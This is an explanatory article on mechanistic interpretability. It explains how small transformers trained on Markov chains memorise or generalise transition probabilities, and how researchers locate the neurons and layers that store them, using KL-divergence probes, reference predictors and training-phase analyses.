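# Finding the neurons that encode learned transitions: memorising and generalising circuits in transformers

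## Transitions, neurons and the two ways to predict the next state

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of items, such as words or symbols, and outputs a probability for each item that could come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until those probabilities fit the training sequences. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train very small ones on artificial sequences, in which each item depends on the one before it according to a fixed table of probabilities. After training, the weights of such a network may store the table, or they may implement a procedure that estimates the probabilities from each input sequence.

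Researchers who look for neurons that encode learned transitions want to tell these two cases apart and find the units that hold particular probabilities. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into parts and work out what each part does, or start from a given role and look for the parts that fill it. The search for transition neurons mostly starts from the role, which is a known row of probabilities.

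### Markov chains and transition matrices

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each move is a transition. A transition matrix lists all the transition probabilities, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. For a chain with states X, Y and Z it might be:

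| Current state | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first row is the next-state distribution for X. From X, the chain stays at X with probability 0.1, moves to Y with probability 0.7 and moves to Z with probability 0.2. Every row sums to 1. Over a long run, this chain spends about 31% of its time at X, 39% at Y and 30% at Z. These shares are its stationary distribution, which describes the chain in much less detail than the matrix does, since many matrices have the same stationary distribution.

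The relevant experiments use many chains at once. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, draw K random transition matrices over C states before training (they write N for K and k for C). For each training sequence, they pick one chain and run it for 512 steps. The network receives the states but no label identifying the chain. C is usually 10, and K ranges from 4 to 2,048. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use almost the same task but put the distributions in the columns of their matrices rather than the rows.

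### Recalling a chain or estimating it

Suppose training used only two chains, equally often. One is the chain in the table. The other is a "sticky" chain in which each state repeats with probability 0.6 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.2. The trained network receives the sequence X, Y, X, Y, Z, X, Y, X and has to output probabilities for the next state.

A memorising solution uses the sequence only to work out which stored chain produced it. The seven transitions have a joint probability of 0.7³ × 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.0077, under the first chain and 0.2⁷, or about 0.000013, under the sticky chain. The first chain is about 600 times more likely, so its row for X gets nearly all the weight, and the predicted probabilities of X, Y and Z are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20.

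A generalising solution counts transitions in the sequence instead of using stored chains. X has occurred three times before the final position, and Y followed every time. The raw frequencies would put all the probability on Y, which is too confident after three observations. If all next-state distributions are equally plausible at the outset, applying Bayes' rule means adding one to each count, which gives a prediction of (1/6, 4/6, 1/6), or about (0.17, 0.67, 0.17).

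Recall is the more accurate method here. Gibson and colleagues point out that, in general, identifying a chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating one. But if the sequence is X, Z, X, Z, X, Z, X, from a chain outside the training set, the memorising solution can still only average its two matrices. It puts 77% of the weight on the first and 23% on the sticky one, so it predicts Y with probability 0.59, although Y has not appeared. Counting gives Z a probability of 0.67.

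Park and colleagues call the two approaches "retrieval" and "inference" and note that both are forms of Bayesian averaging. They differ in the prior, the set of chains considered possible before any evidence comes in. For retrieval, the prior is the finite list of training matrices, and for inference it is the whole range of matrices from which the experimenters drew that list. Each approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four reference predictors.

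In this work, "memorising" means storing the transition matrices. Park and colleagues generate fresh sequences at every training step, so the network is unlikely to meet the same sequence twice and has little to gain from storing sequences. A matrix over C states has C × (C − 1) free numbers, because the last entry of each row follows from the others. With ten states, 4 chains amount to 360 numbers and 2,048 chains to 184,320, whereas a counting procedure needs the same amount of storage however many chains there are. As one would expect from this, the variety and size of the training data affect which solution appears. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, tested networks on matrices absent from training. They found that above a threshold in network size and training-set size, the networks learned to estimate transition probabilities from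 context instead of memorising the training patterns.

### Inside a small transformer

Gibson and colleagues' network has roughly 91,000 weights, based on the dimensions they give, and the same kinds of parts as a large language model. An embedding matrix turns each state into a vector of 64 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the sequence. Two layers follow, each with an attention block and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward layer". Every block takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

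Only attention moves information between positions. For each position, the attention block scores that position and every earlier one, using the vectors at the two positions and the distance between them. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The MLP block treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function that brings strongly negative values close to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to 64 numbers.

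At the end, an unembedding matrix maps the stream to ten scores, or logits, one for each state. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 0, 1.95 and 0.69 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the first row of the table above. Before each block and before the unembedding, the network also normalises the vector, shifting and rescaling its entries to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

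Because the blocks only add to the stream, its final value is the sum of the embedding, the two attention outputs and the two MLP outputs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this additive structure critical because it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from single components. Passing one component's output alone through the unembedding and softmax gives a distribution over next states, called the component's direct output distribution.

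The architecture gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for stored transition matrices in the MLP blocks. Identifying a chain requires evidence from many positions, so it must involve attention. Once the chain and the current state are available at one position, an MLP block can look up the right row of the matrix by itself. But if there were only one chain to learn, the embedding and unembedding matrices could together hold its whole table without any neurons. Experiments are therefore needed to find where a trained network stores its transition probabilities.

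### Neurons as keys and values

A neuron is one of the hidden units of an MLP block, which has 256 of them in the network just described. Its input weights determine when it "fires", meaning that its activation is large, and its output weights determine what it adds to the stream. To compute the activation, the network multiplies each entry of the normalised stream by its input weight, sums the products and applies the nonlinear function. It then multiplies the output weights, a vector of 64 numbers, by the activation. The block sums the resulting vectors from all its neurons, plus a constant vector in some designs, and adds the total to the stream.

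The reading of these pairs as a memory goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Others had noticed the formal resemblance before; they set out to find what the memories contain. In their terms the input weights are a key, which detects a pattern in the preceding text, and the output weights are a value, which favours the words likely to follow that pattern. (Attention blocks have "keys" and "values" too, but those are different objects.)

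"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly sampled neurons, graduate students looked for recurring patterns in the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. Some patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and others concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The paper also passed each neuron's output weights through the unembedding and softmax to rank the words it promotes. It then compared the top-ranked word with the word that followed in the neuron's strongest training passage. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random word.

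The upper layers do far better than chance on this test, but it finds no match for the great majority of neurons. Single neurons also usually did not determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. Geva and colleagues also warn that the probabilities they derive from output weights are uncalibrated, because the activation multiplies those weights and changes how peaked the distribution is. Without normalisation, a neuron whose output weights give (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) at an activation of 1 would give (0.02, 0.91, 0.07) at an activation of 2. The ranking stays the same but the probabilities change, which matters when comparing them with a row of a matrix.

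Zhang and colleagues still use the key-value view, defining a neuron as a pair of key and value weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to current models, whose MLP blocks often contain an extra gating matrix that helps to set the activation. The paper compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations in a form that is easier to interpret. The two scored in a similar range on standard benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks are poor at telling good features from bad ones. On one that measures how well a few features predict properties of a text, the neurons in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83, the autoencoder 0.85 and a transformer with random weights 0.80.

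Applied to Markov chains, the key-value idea predicts a neuron that fires when the current state is X and the evidence points to one particular chain. Its output weights alone would give that chain's row for X. A network may not have a separate neuron for each row, however. Sixty-four chains of ten states have 640 rows, more than the 512 neurons in the network of Gibson and colleagues. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, because networks can store more items than they have neurons by spreading each item over many neurons (superposition).

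### Measuring a match and testing a cause

To compare a neuron's distribution with a row of a matrix, researchers need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same states it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(j) · ln[ p(j) / q(j) ],

where the sum runs over all states j. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

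If the target q is the row for X, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and a component's direct output distribution p is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln(5/7) + 0.3 × ln 1.5 = 0.139 − 0.168 + 0.122, or about 0.092 nats. A component that gave each state a probability of one third would score 0.324. Swapping the target and output changes 0.092 to 0.085. Park and colleagues put the network's distribution first when they score its predictions against the true matrix, whereas Gibson and colleagues put the reference distribution first, so small differences between figures from the two papers mean little.

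A low divergence shows only that a neuron's output weights resemble a row. Even if they match it perfectly, the neuron might never fire when that row is relevant. To test whether a component affects the prediction, researchers ablate it. They set its contribution to zero or replace it with an average over many inputs, then measure how much the prediction changes. Gibson and colleagues use averages. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also describes versions that add random noise or substitute the activation from another input.

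Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a network into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes running the network on two inputs, then rerunning it on one of them with a single component's activation replaced by its stored value from the other run. If this moves the prediction towards the other run's prediction, the component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

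### Why the experiments are small

Nobody knows the true probability of each word after a given passage of English, so Geva and colleagues had to judge a neuron's output weights by the single word that followed in one training passage. In the Markov task, the experimenters generate the transition matrices, so they can compare a neuron's whole distribution with the exact row it supposedly encodes and measure the error in nats. They can also run the same search on a new matrix that the network was not trained on, which shows how good a match to expect by chance. The network has only a few hundred neurons, so they can examine all of them, whereas Geva and colleagues had people inspect 160 out of 65,536.

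Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step of reverse engineering, after decomposing a network and describing its parts. Known answers are most useful for this step. Park and colleagues chose a task rich enough to reproduce many effects that others had reported in transformers that learn from context, but simple enough to model mathematically. However, a ten-state chain in which the next state depends only on the current one is much simpler than the text a language model predicts, where the next word can depend on anything earlier and the vocabulary can be as large as the roughly 270,000 tokens in Geva and colleagues' model.

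## Telling from a model's predictions whether it memorises or generalises

The simplest way to detect memorisation is to compare a network's accuracy on chains from its training set with its accuracy on new ones. This comparison is fair in the Markov task because Park and colleagues draw the training and test matrices in the same way, choosing each row uniformly from all probability distributions over the ten states. The two sets differ only in that the network has trained on sequences from one of them.

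To score a network, they first turn its predictions into a matrix. They generate ten sequences of 400 states from one chain, each ending in a different state, and treat the network's prediction after each sequence as one row. They then compute the KL divergence between each predicted row and the true one, weight it by the share of time the chain spends in that row's state, and average over 30 repetitions.

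Each network has two layers and trains for about 108,000 steps, with 128 fresh sequences per step. After 839 steps, networks trained on few chains predict those chains well and new ones badly. The error on new chains falls slowly as the number of training chains K increases, then drops abruptly at K = 64. Above K = 64, it is almost the same as the error on training chains.

A large gap between the two errors is good evidence that a network relies on stored matrices. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a network that has only learned to track how often each state occurs will be equally mediocre on both sets. So researchers also compare the network with predictors whose methods they know.

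### Four reference predictors

The memorising and generalising predictors each come in a version for single states (unigrams) and one for neighbouring pairs (bigrams). For a sequence of t states that ends in state i, the two generalising predictors give state j the following probability of coming next:

- Unigram generalisation: p(j) = n(j) / t
- Bigram generalisation: p(j) = [n(i→j) + 1] / [m(i) + C]

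Here n(j) is the number of times j occurs, n(i→j) is the number of times j directly follows i, and m(i) is the number of times i occurs before the final position.

The two memorising predictors average the rows for state i from all K stored matrices:

p(j) = Σₐ wₐ · Tₐ(i, j)

Tₐ(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j in chain a. The weights wₐ sum to 1, and each is proportional to the frequency of chain a in training multiplied by the likelihood of the sequence under that chain. The predictors compute this likelihood differently:

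- Unigram memorisation: the product of πₐ(x) over all states x in the sequence, where πₐ is the stationary distribution of chain a
- Bigram memorisation: the product of Tₐ(x, y) over all transitions from x to y in the sequence

Unigram memorisation therefore ignores the order of the states when it identifies the chain, but still predicts with a full stored row.

In the earlier example with the sequence X, Y, X, Y, Z, X, Y, X and two stored chains, the observed transitions made the first chain about 600 times more likely than the sticky one. But the frequencies of the single states barely distinguish the two chains. X occurs four times, Y three times and Z once, so the likelihood under the first chain is 0.315⁴ × 0.387³ × 0.298, or about 0.00017. The sticky chain spends a third of its time in each state, so its likelihood is (1/3)⁸, or about 0.00015. The first chain therefore gets a weight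 of 53% and the sticky chain 47%, and the prediction is close to an even blend of their rows for X.

The table gives all four predictions for this sequence, and for a second sequence that contains the same states in another order.

| Predictor | Next X, Y, Z after X, Y, X, Y, Z, X, Y, X | Next X, Y, Z after X, X, Y, Y, X, Z, Y, X |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram generalisation | 0.500, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.500, 0.375, 0.125 |
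| Bigram generalisation | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Unigram memorisation | 0.34, 0.46, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.46, 0.20 |
| Bigram memorisation | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.52, 0.20 |

On long sequences from training chains, the differences between the predictors shrink. Gibson and colleagues calculated how quickly each predictor improves when there are 128 stored chains. Bigram memorisation comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while unigram memorisation needs about 1,000. Bigram generalisation becomes comparable to bigram memorisation only at around 10,000 states. The training sequences in these experiments have a few hundred states, so a network that can already count transitions can still improve its predictions by memorising.

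On new chains, the memorising predictors do worse, and longer sequences can make them worse still. A longer sequence should help them find the most similar stored matrix, but in a ten-state chain even that matrix is usually a poor guide. The average divergence between two randomly drawn rows is 0.9 nats, compared with only about 0.37 from a random row to the uniform distribution. The nearest of many stored matrices is closer than a typical one, but Park and colleagues found in simulations that, as the number of states grows, it ends up further from a new matrix than the average of all stored matrices. After a short sequence, the weights are still spread over many chains, so the prediction stays near that average, but as the sequence gets longer they concentrate on a single wrong chain.

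The predictors also provide a comparison for networks that never trained on the task. Park and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1 language models sequences of digits from a random ten-state Markov chain. When the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the models' error fell between those of unigram and bigram generalisation, and the largest model, with 405 billion weights, did best.

### Shuffling the sequence

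The second sequence in the table illustrates the first of the more specific tests. Shuffling a sequence preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the transition information, so it leaves the predictions of both unigram predictors unchanged and disrupts those of both bigram predictors.

Park and colleagues run the network on sequences from training chains, then shuffle the sequences and run it again. To get a score, they divide the increase in error by the error of a predictor that ignores transitions and knows only the chain's stationary distribution, then clip the result to between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means shuffling barely changed the error. A score of 1 means shuffling added at least as much error as that predictor makes.

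This test cannot detect memorisation by itself, because shuffling affects both a network that counts transitions and one that uses them to identify a stored chain.

### Comparing predictions with fresh random matrices

To test for memorisation, Park and colleagues draw as many new random matrices as there are in the training set. They then generate sequences from a chain that belongs to neither set and estimate a transition matrix from the network's predictions. If the network uses only the sequence, this estimate should be about equally close to the nearest matrix in each set. If it relies on stored matrices, the estimate should be closer to the nearest training matrix.

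The score is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest training-matrix divergence to the smallest random-matrix divergence, again limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the nearest training matrix is 0.1 nats from the network's matrix and the nearest random one is 0.4 nats away, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. A network that reproduces a training matrix exactly scores 1. The training and random sets must be the same size because the nearest member of a larger set tends to be closer.

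The score can miss memorisation when a network blends many stored matrices evenly. The network depends on all of them, but the average of many random matrices is nearly uniform and does not closely resemble any one. Gibson and colleagues had a related problem when they compared networks directly with the four predictors. At large K, some networks matched both unigram memorisation and unigram generalisation, because both predictors give nearly uniform distributions.

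### Fitting a mixture of predictors

Both scores sort networks into categories, but a network may combine several methods. Park and colleagues therefore fit a weighted average of the four predictors to the network's output. They choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise the squared difference between the network's probabilities and those of the weighted average. They fit the weights on 300 chains, using only sequences from the training distribution.

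The fit is very close, with a squared error of around 0.001 in most settings, rising to about 0.005 where one predictor is replacing another. To check whether any four predictors could fit this well, the researchers repeated the procedure with four arbitrary ones, such as a fixed random matrix and a rule that always predicts the same state. The weights of these predictors stayed nearly constant throughout training. When all eight predictors were available, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

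The strongest evidence for the method comes from data it was not fitted to. Park and colleagues used weights fitted to training chains to predict the network's error on new chains, including when that error would rise and fall during training. The predicted errors were close but slightly too high. One explanation they suggest is that the network memorises on top of a generalising method and switches to stored matrices more readily when a sequence resembles the training data. If so, a single set of weights cannot fully describe the network.

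The mix also depends on sequence length, so a network can look like a memoriser at one length and not at another. With 16 training chains, the error on new chains at one stage of training first rises as the sequence gets longer and then falls. Park and colleagues attribute this to the network first settling on a wrong stored chain and then, once it has more of the sequence, relying on the frequencies of single states instead.

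Averages over chains can also hide differences between them. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss on each training chain with that of bigram generalisation. No method that uses the sequence alone should do better on average than this predictor, so they counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss was more than 0.001 nats lower. They chose this margin because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, which could not memorise any, varied by about that much. When K was above roughly 256, the network memorised only some of its chains, even after long training.

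### Phases during training

Park and colleagues applied their tests to weights saved at many points in training, for each value of K. The results divide into four regions, or phases, and one predictor describes the network best in each. Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases with shorter sequences of 256 states, values of K from 8 to 1,024 and training runs of a million steps.

At nearly every K, training begins with unigram generalisation. With few chains, the network moves on to unigram memorisation and then gradually to bigram memorisation. With many chains, it skips unigram memorisation and switches abruptly to bigram generalisation. As the network moves through these stages, its training loss flattens out near the loss of one predictor and then falls towards that of the next. Gibson and colleagues also varied the architecture and the data and found all four phases in every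 version except a network with one layer, which never reached either bigram phase.

Between these extremes, the network generalises first and memorises later. Park and colleagues found that for K = 128, error on both training and new chains fell sharply at about 600 steps. After that, error kept falling on training chains but rose again on new ones. The mixture weights for K = 64 show why. Bigram generalisation took over from unigram generalisation, but after about 1,000 steps bigram memorisation slowly began to replace it. They observed this temporary generalisation mostly between 32 and 1,024 chains. At K = 2,048, memorisation had not noticeably returned by the end of training.

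Park and colleagues demonstrated this reversal by giving networks the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which their random matrices would almost never produce. During the bigram generalisation phase, the networks continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training restored bigram memorisation, they instead generated the sequence of a similar training chain, and their accuracy fell to one third.

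This is a normal result of minimising the error on the training chains, where memorisation is more accurate. Memorisation takes longer to learn, so its advantage appears later. The training loss decreases smoothly throughout, so that curve alone does not reveal that the network has lost the ability to handle new chains.

### A race between two circuits

The first boundary is the number of chains, K, above which networks go from unigram generalisation to bigram generalisation rather than to unigram memorisation. Gibson and colleagues place it at about 94 chains. To find it, they measured the share of the second layer's attention that goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, a pattern specific to bigram generalisation. They counted a network as having reached bigram generalisation if this share rose above 0.45 within 10,000 steps, and searched for the lowest K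 at which this happened.

The boundary between memorising and generalising is sharp. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random starting weights. Some switched to bigram generalisation early in training, and the others still had not after 50,000 steps. If the number of chains determined which method was better, these networks should all end up with the same one. The split suggests that small early differences decide the outcome.

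Gibson and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two circuits, one for unigram memorisation and one for bigram generalisation. The network's prediction is a weighted average of theirs:

p = g · p₁ + (1 − g) · p₂

Training increases the gate g whenever the first circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the second does. The gate also scales how fast each circuit learns. At g = 0.8, the first circuit's learning signal is multiplied by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

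Memorisation takes longer as the number of chains, K, increases, but the time at which bigram generalisation appears does not depend on K, provided K is above the boundary. At around 94 chains, the two take about equally long.

Two interventions test the explanation. In the first, Gibson and colleagues slowed down bigram generalisation, which, unlike unigram memorisation, needs first-layer attention from each position to the one before it. They cut the learning signal for that attention to a tenth, left the rest of the network unchanged and trained for ten times as many steps. The boundary moved up by a factor of about two. In the second, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP block a learned vector that identified the true chain. The boundary moved up by a factor of about ten.

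Slowing down generalisation is the cleaner test because it does not change what the network can store or compute. If storage capacity alone fixed the boundary, the boundary should not have moved. The label is a less specific intervention because it gives the network information it would otherwise have to infer, which makes memorisation more accurate as well as faster. However, Gibson and colleagues checked that the label did not affect the learning of bigram generalisation at large K. Each result comes from only four random starts, but both shifts are in the direction predicted by a race between memorisation and generalisation.

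The figure of 94 is specific to one set-up. Park and colleagues used longer sequences and a lower learning rate, and found bigram generalisation at 64 chains. When they replaced the network's position encoding with learned position vectors, the boundary moved from 64 to 256 chains. They suspect that learned vectors make it harder for the network to form the attention pattern that bigram methods need.

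### Network width and the variety of the data

If the boundary depends on the speed of memorisation, anything that makes memorising easier should raise it. Several results from Park and colleagues fit this prediction. With 16 neurons in each MLP block instead of the usual 256, both kinds of memorisation were much weaker and bigram generalisation appeared with only 32 chains. With 1,024 neurons, a network trained on 64 chains never reached bigram generalisation. Widening the whole network, from vectors of 64 numbers to 256, raised the number of chains it needed to generalise 16-fold, to 1,024.

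Reducing the number of states from ten to two had an even larger effect, and 2,048 chains were no longer enough for bigram generalisation to dominate. A plausible reason is that two-state matrices contain less information to store. Each has two free numbers, so 2,048 of them contain 4,096, about as many as 46 ten-state matrices, which is below the boundary for ten states.

Lepage and colleagues found a threshold in network size when they trained two-layer networks on chains with 30 states, using vectors of 8 to 512 numbers and between 1 and 10,000 training matrices. Wide networks switched suddenly from memorising to generalising as the number of matrices grew, but networks with vectors of up to 32 numbers learned neither method when there were many matrices. Lepage and colleagues conclude that these narrower networks lack the capacity, and point out that 32 is close to the number of states.

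The two findings are compatible if a network needs some minimum width to count transitions and any further width mainly helps it memorise. Park and colleagues' narrowest network had vectors of 32 numbers for ten states, so it may already have been above the minimum. The amount of training could also explain the difference, because Lepage and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps and wider networks learn more per step. Park and colleagues also saw an apparent minimum width when they compared networks after 10,000 steps. It disappeared when they gave all networks the same amount of computation, which allows narrow networks many more steps. The narrow networks then generalised more readily than the wide ones. Training the narrow 30-state networks for longer would show whether they lack capacity or just need more training.

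Lepage and colleagues also prevented memorisation without collecting more chains, by training on a single matrix but randomly relabelling the 30 states for every sequence. A stored row is of little use if its states change names each time, and the network learned to estimate transitions about as well as one that saw a new matrix with every sequence. Whether a network memorises apparently depends on how many different tables it would have to store, and relabelling turns one matrix into 30! (about 10³²) matrices.

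A network that generalises to new matrices may still do worse on matrices unlike those it trained on. Lepage and colleagues trained their standard networks on matrices in which a few transitions have most of the probability. The networks' error increased considerably on matrices with more even rows and on chains with fewer states. Most of these experiments test on new matrices from the training distribution, which would not reveal such limits.

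### Competition and cooperation

Before the two interventions, Nguyen and Reddy had proposed that learning speeds set the boundary, in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024). In-context learning means adapting to the input without changing the weights. Other work had treated the boundary as a limit on capacity. Gibson and colleagues argue that both accounts are right, but about different boundaries. Speed determines which method comes first, and capacity determines whether memorisation can eventually take over. They estimate that it cannot do so beyond several thousand chains.

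In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which in-context learning appears and later gives way to a strategy that depends partly on the weights and partly on the context. The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of their circuits. In their set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slow, simultaneous development of the strategy that later replaced it.

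This matters for the race model, which assumes that each circuit has its own weights. The assumption is reasonable for the boundary at 94 chains, because unigram memorisation does not use the attention pattern that bigram generalisation depends on. It is less safe for the later change from bigram generalisation to bigram memorisation, because both need information about the previous state, so learning one may make the other faster to learn. Singh and colleagues also used their analysis to find a set-up in which in-context learning persists, so its loss is not inevitable.

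### Where the stored matrices are

All the tests based on predictions treat the network as a function from sequences to probabilities. Two networks with identical outputs would therefore receive the same shuffle score, the same score against random matrices and the same mixture weights, even if one kept its matrices in the second MLP block and the other divided them between both blocks.

The experiments with narrow and wide MLP blocks suggest that the blocks help to store the matrices. But changing the number of neurons changes how the whole network trains, and it does not show where a particular network stores a matrix. Outputs also cannot show whether an unused circuit is still present, and Park and colleagues raise the possibility that the circuit for bigram generalisation survives after memorisation takes over. To locate stored transition probabilities, researchers have to examine the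 components themselves. Park and colleagues began to do so by comparing neurons in the last MLP block with rows of the training matrices.

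## Comparing a whole layer's output with known transition probabilities

A whole layer is easier to compare with a transition matrix than a single neuron is, because researchers do not have to guess how the layer divides the matrix among its neurons. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Birth of a Transformer*, using what they call a memory recall probe. They isolated a feed-forward layer from the rest of the network, gave it one token at a time, and measured how far its output was from the known next-token probabilities.

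### A task with global and local transitions

Each sequence is 256 characters long and comes from a Markov chain with 65 states, one for each distinct character in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. The transition probabilities match how often each character follows another in that text. These global transitions are the same in every sequence, except after a few "trigger" characters. For each trigger, the experimenters draw a new output character for every sequence, and it always follows the trigger in that sequence. For example, if "a" is a trigger, it might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in the next.

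In Park and colleagues' task, a model can make the same prediction by recall or by estimation, whereas here the two apply to different positions. The model can store the global transitions in its weights, but it can only infer what follows a sequence's triggers from earlier in that sequence. From the second occurrence of a trigger onward, a standard two-layer transformer predicted the output character with over 99% accuracy when all sequences had the same triggers, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer network reached about 55%. The two-layer network relies on an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

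Bietti and colleagues did most of their analysis on a simpler network with vectors of 128 numbers. They froze the embeddings and unembeddings at random values, left out normalisation and replaced the MLP blocks with a single linear layer after the second attention block. This layer is a 128 × 128 matrix, which they expected to store the global transitions.

### The probe

Let e(i) be the embedding of token i, W the feed-forward matrix, U the unembedding matrix and T(i, ·) the row of global probabilities for token i. With C tokens, the probe computes

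D = (1/C) Σᵢ KL( softmax(U W e(i)) ‖ T(i, ·) ).

For each token, the comparison multiplies the embedding by W, applies the unembedding and softmax, and computes the divergence from the true row of transition probabilities. It then averages over all tokens, so a rare character counts as much as a common one, unlike in Park and colleagues' error measure.

A layer has learned something about transitions only if it scores lower than a baseline that ignores its input and always outputs the chain's long-run state frequencies. For the three-state chain above, that baseline scores about 0.13 nats.

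For an attention matrix, the target is instead a list of pairs, such as "position 8 should attend to position 7". Bietti and colleagues measure recall, the share of pairs in which the correct partner gets the highest score. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, used this score to test the first attention layer. With a separate vector for each absolute position, the layer failed to store most of the links to the previous token beyond position 128, although the training sequences had 256 tokens. With vectors for relative positions, it stored over 90% of the links. The divergence is a better test than recall for a row of a transition matrix, because it depends on the probabilities of all the tokens and not only on which one ranks first.

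### How one matrix can hold the table

Bietti and colleagues give an explicit formula for a matrix that would pass the test:

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ ln T(i, j) · u(j) e(i)ᵀ

Here u(j) is the output embedding of token j, which is row j of the unembedding matrix. If all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the matrix u(j) e(i)ᵀ maps e(i) to u(j) and every other token's embedding to zero. A sum of such matrices is called an associative memory, because it stores links between pairs of vectors.

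Multiplying W by the embedding of X removes the terms for other current tokens and leaves Σⱼ ln T(X, j) · u(j). The unembedding then takes the dot product of this vector with each output embedding, so the logit for token k is ln T(X, k). Softmax turns these logarithms back into the original probabilities. For the row (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the logits are −2.30, −0.36 and −1.61.

Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Wang and Sato replace the zero probabilities of transitions that never occur with a small positive number. Otherwise the network could never predict such a transition, however often it appeared in the context.

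Training produces a matrix of the same form. At each step, gradient descent adds a multiple of u(j) e(i)ᵀ for every pair of tokens i and j. The multiple is positive if the model currently gives j too little probability after i, and negative if it gives too much. Bietti and colleagues show that training is a convex problem when the embeddings are fixed and the token's embedding is the only input, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

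### Interference between embeddings

Random vectors are only approximately at right angles, so the formula mixes rows. With d numbers per vector, the dot product of two random embeddings is typically around 1/√d, or 0.09 for d = 128. Suppose the embeddings of X and Y have a dot product of 0.3, and Y's row is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Given X, the layer outputs the logits for X plus 0.3 times the logits for Y, which changes the prediction from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to about (0.124, 0.662, 0.214).

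That error is small, but many such errors add up. If all 65 characters were equally likely, every entry in the formula would be ln(1/65), or −4.17, and all logits should be equal. With random vectors of 128 numbers, the overlaps between output embeddings alone would give the logits a standard deviation of about 3, so the prediction would be far from uniform. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining how a matrix can store a table than for constructing such a matrix at this size.

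A trained matrix can do better with other coefficients. With 65 tokens and 128 dimensions, the random embeddings are linearly independent, so for any transition table without zeros, some matrix reproduces it exactly. This no longer holds when there are many more tokens than dimensions, because a d × d matrix can only produce a table of logits with rank at most d, and some transition tables need a higher rank.

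A matrix can still store many associations if storing one only requires the correct output's logit to be higher than all the others. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion to study links between single items, such as a country and its capital. With random embeddings, a d × d matrix can store up to roughly d² links, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas orthogonal embeddings allow at most d. These capacities do not carry over to whole rows of transition probabilities, because interference can distort the other probabilities while leaving the correct answer ranked first. A large layer could therefore have nearly perfect recall and still show a substantial KL divergence from the known probabilities.

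### What the probe showed during training

When Bietti and colleagues trained all the layers together, the divergence between the feed-forward matrix and the global table fell quickly in the first iterations, as did the network's error on global transitions. Accuracy after triggers took longer to improve. They suggest this is because the current token predicts the next one well from the start, while the attention layers at first spread their weight almost evenly over the sequence and contribute mostly noise.

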